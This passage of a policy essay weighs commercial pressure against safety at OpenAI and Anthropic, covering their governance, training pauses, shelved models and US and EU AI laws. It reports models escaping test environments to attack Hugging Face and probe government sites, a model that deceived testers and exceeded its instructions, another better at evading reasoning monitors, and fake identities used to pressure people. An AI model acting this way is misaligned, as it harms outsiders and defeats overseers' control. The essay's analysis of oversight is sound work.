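| Who chooses the overseers | The foundation's board chooses its own members | Trustees choose new trustees |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four, a founder-controlled vote three |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop it | Safety and Security Committee, or the board | The board; the trust mainly by replacing directors |
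| Known test | Board dismissed Altman in 2023; he returned within days | No known refusal or removal of a director |

Neither company's overseers are publicly known to have stopped a release that its executives wanted. They may never have needed to, or they may have persuaded the executives in private.

The most serious test of formal control came in November 2023, before OpenAI's restructuring, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and investors pressed for his return. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

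OpenAI's board did not say that it dismissed Altman over a particular safety decision, so this wasn't a case of profit overriding a safety rule. Staff may also have supported him because they trusted him or because the board explained itself so badly. But the episode showed that directors with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to use it if staff would leave with the executive and investors would move their money too. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem, since the company's employees also own shares.

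### What departing staff said

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people until he resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. His account carries some weight because he had seen the decisions first-hand and was criticising a company in which he had a financial interest. But he joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon afterwards, and research leaders nearly always want more resources.

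Leike's statement mainly supports the bias claim, since he described a general preference for products. His complaint about computing power comes closer to describing an override. In 2023 OpenAI promised his team's field 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Reports in 2024 said that the team never received close to that share. A shortfall in the first year did not necessarily break a four-year promise, but OpenAI made the promise harder to keep by dissolving the team after Leike left.

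In April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business, twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that its leaders had used it to persuade people to join. Because the brief concerns a promise about the company's structure, it supports the prediction that OpenAI would give safety less weight once investors had more control, but it is not evidence that the company had already set aside a safety rule. The next month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan and kept the nonprofit in charge.

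Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, accused its leaders of betraying a charity for their own gain. At the trial in 2026, a former employee, Rosie Campbell, testified that OpenAI had moved from research towards products, and that Microsoft had made a version of GPT-4 available in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. This is the best evidence for an override in the dispute, because an action broke a rule. But the action was Microsoft's, Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, and a misunderstanding between the partners could explain it as well as a hurry to launch could.

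In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether its leaders had betrayed its mission, so neither side can use the outcome as evidence about safety. Even a verdict for Musk would have concerned what OpenAI owed to a charity and its donors, rather than whether anyone had released a model too early.

More people left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who stayed for less than a year; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios gives no reasons for their departures, so the list supports none of the three claims. Senior people in AI leave for many reasons, including better offers. Their silence doesn't prove that they were content either, since someone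 who still owns shares may prefer not to criticise the company. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. If it keeps that promise, outsiders should find its departures easier to interpret.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In 2024 OpenAI's preparedness team had a week to test GPT-4o. On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the report and says that the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

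OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that strong research leaders covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI, and that all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Both sides accept that OpenAI has given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists, though this may be partly about what counts as a team.

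The change could make safety work better or worse. A specialist who works beside the people building a model hears about problems earlier and can fix them more easily. But Constantin worries mainly that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, which is reasonable because a danger can involve several fields at once. A model that hacks well and can also improve itself may be more dangerous than two separate assessments would suggest. A specialist inside a product team may also find it harder to object to a launch than one on a separate team would.

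The dispute doesn't support the override claim, because nobody has shown that the reorganisation broke one of OpenAI's rules. It supports the bias claim only weakly, because the link with the listing comes from the company's reported wording, and "streamlining" before a listing could mean saving money, tidying an awkward organisation chart or reducing resistance to launches. Comparing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations before and after July, with the reasons for each, would provide better evidence.

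### How safety can pay

OpenAI was preparing for its listing in August 2026 when it slowed work on Astra, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the month it went public. Both companies would probably have avoided that timing if investors simply punished caution.

Customers are one reason caution might be profitable. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats badly behaved models as an operational risk that grows as companies give AI agents more freedom and access to their systems. A failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so a serious accident would presumably hurt its sales more than a similar accident would hurt a less careful rival's.

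Staff can also influence safety decisions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. If he is right, the departures that critics cite as a sign of pressure on safety also push the company to be safer. He added that how long and thorough such efforts are would depend partly on "market pressures".

Raising capital can also help safety. Anthropic could spend more than $1 billion on safety research using just 1 per cent of the money from its listing. The money also makes the company less dependent on its next launch. But Anthropic has said only that it will use the money for general purposes, including computing, and some of that computing will go into building more capable models. Investors who paid $83 a share will expect those models to earn a return.

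These incentives work best against failures that hurt customers, such as an agent deleting a firm's files, and much less well against the disasters that companies wrote their safety frameworks to address. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that can't cover a risk has no reason to charge more for it or to inspect the safeguards.

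Liability has a similar limit, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 billion would remove the danger. The public's expected loss is $100 billion, so for the public the safeguard is well worth its cost. But a company worth $1.3 trillion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $13 billion, which is $7 billion less than the safeguard costs. The owner of the unguarded machine in Kinnersly's day faced the same kind of calculation, but could usually have afforded to pay for the injury.

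A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies should want the $20 billion safeguard, since a catastrophe would damage its other investments. Some shareholders may therefore be more cautious than the companies' managers. At Anthropic they could not insist on the safeguard, because the founders' majority lets them outvote cautious shareholders as well as impatient ones.

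## Cases in which AI companies delayed or stopped work

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model they could have sold, which they would not have done if commercial pressure always won. These cases are the best evidence against the critics' thesis, although the companies stopped different things for different reasons, and usually only briefly.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

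Anthropic's safety framework doesn't seem to have required this, since its main capability thresholds concern weapons and automated AI research, not hacking, and no publicly known accident forced the decision. Some evidence supported the stated reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

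The financial cost of the restriction is harder to estimate. Anthropic presumably lost some sales, but the organisations that got early access were also potential customers, and giving them something their competitors couldn't have is a reasonable way to win their business.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first training pause

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says that the model mainly responsible was one the company had built for internal research and never meant to release.

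OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Work on products continued, so customers would have noticed little, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

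Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had suspended its staff's access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, after the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. But that suspension affected the use of a finished model, not the training of new ones.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computing used to investigate the incident cost $4 million to $15 million. That is trivial for a company seeking investment at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the delay to new models, which probably cost far more.

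On 18 August OpenAI also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

This monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored runs use, so a company with a fixed supply of computers would have to do about a sixth less of that work. OpenAI had saved the extra computing by leaving runs unmonitored, much as a worker saves time by not switching off a jammed press before clearing it. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI made this calculation, and its staff may instead have misjudged which runs were dangerous.

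The company had also missed a warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent, a model working on a task by itself, reach the internet when it should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the May incident was. Testing resumed within days, and the agents' activity stayed hidden until another alert exposed it on 19 July. Important information did not reach the people in charge, much as happened at the shift handover on Piper Alpha.

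We don't know whether anyone felt hurried when the tests resumed. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's technical report showed little reflection on the company's decision-making and safety culture (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi, 2026). Without that reflection, outsiders can see that safeguards were missing but can't tell whether production pressure was the reason.

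### The delay to Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it applied its rule that such models need safeguards during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were ready.

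Much of this work was still on hold on 18 August. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, it limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

One of OpenAI's new tests gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so the delay may have contributed little. The improvement was also uneven, because Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

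### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September another of OpenAI's internal research models gained limited internet access, this time through a configuration error. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI noticed the problem much faster than in July, when the agents had been active for at least 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them, but it still could not reliably stop a run.

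On 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, testing them and running them with tools. A few hours earlier it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI abandoned the run that had caused the incident and planned to start a new one.

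While that pause was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, it had been more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That would have been a strong selling point, but would also have made deception and overreach more dangerous.

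OpenAI kept the rejected model's underlying base model for later versions and quickly released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In its launch announcement, the company said the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. According to the system card, however, it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

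| Case | What the company held back | How long | Stated cost | Rule | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | About two months, until a similar model | No figure | None apparent | A leap in hacking ability |
| First training pause | Reinforcement learning on upcoming models | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | "Great cost", no total | None cited | Hugging Face incident |
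| Astra | Release, and work below the new security standard | Up to 27 days | No separate figure | Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework | Test results and expert assessments |
| Second training pause | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Until six days after the announcement | No figure | None cited | A research model's internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | For good; successor in November | No figure | OpenAI's standard for alignment | Test results |

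### Anthropic's case against a pause in August

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said on 14 August that developers who followed the safeguards in its new 186-page report would not need to pause work on their most capable models. According to Axios's summary, Anthropic's reason was that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. But the company could point out that someone had given the models internet access by mistake, and that they had not broken out of their test environment. If the set-up was at fault, checking it is a more obvious remedy than stopping training.

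That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify Anthropic's confidence. The models still attacked outsiders once they could reach them, so safety depended on nobody repeating the mistake. The UK AI Security Institute had also recently reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into accepting malicious code. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to improve safety. Its safeguards may have been adequate for its August models, but by November it had evidently come to think that some kind of pause was needed despite them.

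### Whether the frameworks caused the restraint

If safety frameworks were the reason companies delayed or stopped work, companies would do so when a model reached a written threshold, even if there had been no accident and the timing was inconvenient. The delay to Astra fits this well. OpenAI wrote the rule before it had a model that the rule applied to, test results triggered the delay, and the company cited the rule when it acted. Robens's defenders would expect self-regulation to work this way.

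The first training pause fits the framework poorly, because it began in July, before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not received that rating. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. The framework therefore slowed work on Astra, which had attacked nobody, after failing to restrain a model that had attacked Hugging Face.

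GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Deception isn't one of the three fields OpenAI's framework covers. But OpenAI had said that a model with Critical hacking ability needs protection against its own unauthorised actions, and Astra's successor was presumably Critical too. The framework may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, although the company spoke of its "bar" for safety and does not seem to have cited a particular clause.

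### An accident as the cause

Safety rules in industry have often followed disasters, as the North Sea's safety cases followed the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. If the same happened in frontier AI, we should see warnings that nobody acted on, then harm, then new safeguards against whatever had just gone wrong.

OpenAI's conduct from May to September closely matches this. It extended its monitoring to the neglected runs only after agents had attacked another company. It also began reviewing its agents' past activity, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. One of these incidents, on an Australian government health portal, happened in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier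 AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated other industries' safety cases as a goal, not a standard that OpenAI already met.

The Hugging Face incident must have been a large part of the reason for OpenAI's new safeguards. The first restrictions came immediately after it, and OpenAI said it had made the work more urgent. Astra's test results were certainly part of the reason too, and OpenAI told reporters in August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

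The restriction on Mythos Preview came three months before the Hugging Face incident in July, so that accident can't easily explain it. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra although the model had not hurt anyone. The July accident may still have contributed indirectly to that rejection, because OpenAI responded to it by demanding stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have met the June standards but failed the September ones, the accident was a major reason for the rejection. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the model's scores and the pass marks for both months.

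### Delay as a cheap or useful choice

A cynic would expect companies to delay only when it costs them little, and to publicise the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. The pauses were indeed short. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks and had released two more models the week before, so it still had recent models to offer customers. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

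The circumstances in September count against this explanation. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company would have wanted something to show. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe AI. OpenAI was also trying to raise money. It could have postponed the launch with a vague excuse, and admitting that the model was deceptive is a poor way to advertise it to businesses that want reliable agents.

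The monitoring is even harder to explain as publicity. An announcement takes almost no resources, but monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, and customers never see it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. If OpenAI had cared only about its image, it could have scaled back the monitoring once attention moved elsewhere.

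In late November OpenAI said that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The claim is probably true, but the statement is weak evidence for it, because the company did not say by how much and was arguing for common rules that would put the same burden on its rivals.

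### Government attention

The companies may instead have been trying to prevent legislation. If so, they would probably have shown more restraint when officials threatened action and less when the threat receded.

AI companies faced plenty of political pressure in the summer. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. In August, the European Union gained powers to inspect models due for release, restrict access to its market and fine developers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). TechSpot notes that a little more than a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had told AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate. But OpenAI had begun the two-week pause in July, so Sanders's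 threat can explain at most the timing and tone of the announcement.

September provides a better test. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and within days of that remark OpenAI had paused training again and abandoned a model. Fear of the White House is therefore a poor explanation for those decisions. OpenAI may still have feared Congress or the European Union, especially as the Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face incident. Government attention clearly mattered in June, but that case isn't an example of self-restraint, because Anthropic withdrew two models in response to the Commerce Department's order.

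In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings and faced the same lawmakers, and models from both had broken into other organisations' systems, but only OpenAI paused its training. Pressure from investors or politicians doesn't easily explain that difference. OpenAI may have paused because its accident was more serious or because it had a written rule for Critical models, and Anthropic may have continued because it believed it had better safeguards. Two companies in one month are too few to show which of these mattered most.

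The accident is the most convincing explanation for the first pause and the new monitoring, while the framework best explains what happened to Astra. Both cases are hard to reconcile with the view that production always comes first, because OpenAI gave up time and computing power in a close race. They are easier to reconcile with the bias claim. Commercial pressure could have distorted OpenAI's judgment while its work seemed to be going well, when it left runs unmonitored and restarted tests within days of a security problem, even if the company acted responsibly once it was alarmed.

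### What outside observers concluded

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. She argued that pacing means developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On this view, 27 days could have been enough for Astra, while another model could need more than six months.

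Toner's test requires someone to decide what is reasonable and whether the company has met that standard. In 2026 the company mostly decided this for itself. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

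In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This should make it easier to check the company's statements, provided the assessors can publish what they find.

Jackson thought that OpenAI deserved credit for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra but that it was "incredibly worrying" for a private company to make the decision at all. His strongest argument is that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were behind and had more to gain from releasing a risky model, so we can't infer from OpenAI's caution how they would behave. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, a power that no embedded assessor is known to have.

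## Legal duties, inspectors and workers' power to stop work

British safety inspectors can stop dangerous work immediately, without going to court or showing that anyone has broken the law. Critics of the Robens system thought self-regulation would fail unless enforcement was firm and workers could safely object. AI companies now have legal duties in California and the European Union, with more to follow in New York and Illinois. But the American laws mostly require companies to follow documents they wrote themselves, and neither California nor Illinois has given an official the power to halt a model's release.

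### What a British employer has to prove

An employer can't escape section 2 of the 1974 Act by writing an undemanding safety policy. If a prosecutor shows that workers were at risk, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Since a coal-mining case in 1949, courts have allowed employers to leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the danger.

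The £1,000 guard would save the firm only £600 but spare other people a loss of £2,000. The firm would almost certainly have to fit it, because a court considers the danger to the worker whether or not the firm would have paid for the injury. In principle, then, the legal duty removes the conflict of interest that Kinnersly complained about, but only if someone enforces it.

Breaking the duty is a crime. The higher courts could impose unlimited fines from the start, though fines in the early 1970s were usually tiny. In 2008 Parliament extended prison sentences of up to two years to most offences. Prosecutors can also charge directors who consented to an offence or whose neglect contributed to it.

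### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since January 2026, these companies have had to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If a company breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

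This is a real change from 2023, when no AI statute backed Anthropic's first policy. But the company still chooses most of the rules it must follow. It must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, and the law sets no limit on the risk it may accept. The legislators mentioned "due care" only in a statement of intent, where they wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking it. The final New York text, published by the New York State Senate, has a nearly identical passage. In Britain, section 2 makes something close to due care compulsory.

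A California State Assembly analysis described the state's bill as "very light-touch". According to another California Legislature analysis, legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* brought audits back. It requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks from 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

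These are sensible protections, but the auditor checks only whether the company has followed its framework and the law, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text on the New York State Senate's website also requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in Illinois.

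The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" whatever their own frameworks contain. This makes it the closest AI equivalent of section 2. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to writing a framework, following it and sending it to the European Commission's AI Office. No court seems to have decided how far the Act requires developers to reduce risks, whereas British judges have been interpreting "reasonably practicable" for decades.

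| Law | Must the company follow its own framework? | Maximum penalty | May it weaken the framework first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1974 Act | It must write a safety policy and carry it out | Unlimited fine; two years in prison for individuals | Yes, but the general duty stays the same |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
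| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently, unless new regulations prevent it |
| Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, on the same terms as California |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, if it signs the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but it must inform the AI Office, and the Act's duty stays the same |

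At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A fine of that size alone would hardly influence a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, although an attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a company preparing to sell shares would dislike the publicity. Three per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at the same rate, would be about $2 billion.

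Laws like California's also give companies a reason to make vague safety promises. It is much harder to penalize a company for breaking a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than for failing to introduce a specific safeguard by a specific date, so lawyers will presumably advise their clients to be vague. The ban on misleading statements doesn't help much, since a vague promise is rarely false.

### Using a competitor clause in California

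Suppose a Californian company's rival releases a model that helps people make biological weapons and refuses no requests. The company responds on 1 March by switching off the classifiers that screen requests to its own model.

If the framework the company published under California's law contains a competitor clause, the company has complied with the framework as long as it met the clause's conditions. The attorney general would have to show that it hadn't met them, for example because switching off the classifiers had meaningfully increased the overall risk. That would be hard to prove, especially if the framework left the judgment to the company.

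If the framework has no such clause, the company must change it. The version of the law in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. The company could rewrite its framework on 1 March, switch off the classifiers the same day and tell the public on 31 March. The wording doesn't settle whether the old version remains binding until the company publishes the new one. The attorney general might argue that it does, and the company would reply that the law expressly allows it 30 days.

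Releasing a new model would bring an earlier deadline, because the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release. But switching off separate classifiers may not count as substantially modifying an existing model, so the public might learn nothing in March unless the clause itself required an announcement.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if they can get it from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't dismiss a danger merely because a rival's model gives the same instructions. It must assess the whole risk and avoid misleading statements about it, but it may then go ahead, because the law sets no maximum level of risk. It must also justify weaker safeguards, but nobody has the job of accepting or rejecting the justification.

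### What OpenAI placed under the law

OpenAI's competitor clause is not in the framework that California's law applies to. In May 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under that law. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond legal requirements.

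| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | None while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level | None until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Development | May continue if the risk is acceptable | Must halt at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Careless rivals | No exception | Section 4.3 allows weaker safeguards on three conditions |
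| Manipulation and loss of control | Both covered, mostly with exploratory methods | Neither is one of its three fields |
| Changes | Published with reasons within 30 days | No legal deadline |

If OpenAI invoked section 4.3, it would be relaxing a voluntary rule. It could not use the clause as a defence if the remaining risk was unacceptable under the legal framework, so to that extent the public is better protected than section 4.3 alone suggests.

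OpenAI's rule about halting the development of Critical models is in an older document, separate from the framework that California enforces, so ignoring the rule would not obviously break the framework. The attorney general could argue that the two documents belong together, because OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices and refers readers to the older one for details of how it approves releases. It would be safer to rely on the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers anything a developer tells the public on the subject. OpenAI could still answer that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

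The legal document gives OpenAI a good deal of discretion. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. Its lawyers oversee changes, and it presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", with no mention of approval. The framework covers models used only inside the company in some cases but not all, mainly where a model might get round human oversight. This limit is notable because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

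But the law did restore a subject that OpenAI had removed from its own rules. In 2025 the company dropped political persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. A year later it included "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework because the European Code treats it as a systemic risk, though OpenAI admits that its methods in this area are at an early stage.

### Federal proposals

The state laws may not last. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and both the Californian and the New York laws could be targets, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The president can't cancel a state law without a court ruling or an Act of Congress, but California's law expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. Levi,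 Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois passed its Act despite strong opposition from the administration.

The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which the state's House passed unanimously. Their support is some evidence that the companies don't oppose all regulation, but they may also have preferred this kind of law to a stricter one. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the three state laws but warned states against adding further requirements or conducting highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts should handle.

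In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the main parts of the state laws and then override them. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release, a power similar to an inspector's power to stop work.

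The institute worries mainly that Congress could override the state laws before CAISI is ready, which might leave companies with no working law above them. Congress could write the override in one sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests and recruit enough people to run them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, and other members of Congress have their own proposals. None seems to have become law by early December 2026.

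### Notices that stop the work

The 1974 Act lets inspectors issue two kinds of order. An improvement notice requires an employer to put right a breach of the law by a set date, at least 21 days away. A prohibition notice stops, immediately if necessary, any activity that the inspector believes carries a risk of serious personal injury. The employer can appeal against a prohibition notice to a tribunal, but normally has to obey the notice in the meantime.

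Under that last rule, production pressure becomes a strong reason to fix the machine, because the employer loses money every hour it stands idle. By contrast, a company that California sues over an AI model can keep selling the model throughout the case, so it benefits from delay.

Powers like these are worth little without people to use them. Tombs and Whyte report that HSE had 1,508 frontline inspectors in April 2003 and 1,333 five years later, a fall of 12 per cent. HSE's largest division carried out 26 per cent fewer inspections in 2004–05 than two years earlier, and HSE investigated 43 per cent fewer major injuries in 2006/07 than five years earlier. Under a 2007 government code, part of regulators' job was to "allow, or even encourage, economic progress". The Department of Energy had been in a similar position offshore, though without a written instruction.

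An AI inspectorate would not need 1,300 people, since the institute counts only about five frontier developers. Fifty inspectors would be ten for each company, a ratio HSE could never reach. It would be hard to find fifty people who understand the models and will work for a government salary when the companies pay far more. Illinois at least avoids depending on the state budget by charging developers for the cost of running its law.

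Existing authorities have quite different powers:

- In California the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports within 15 days and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law creates no inspectors.
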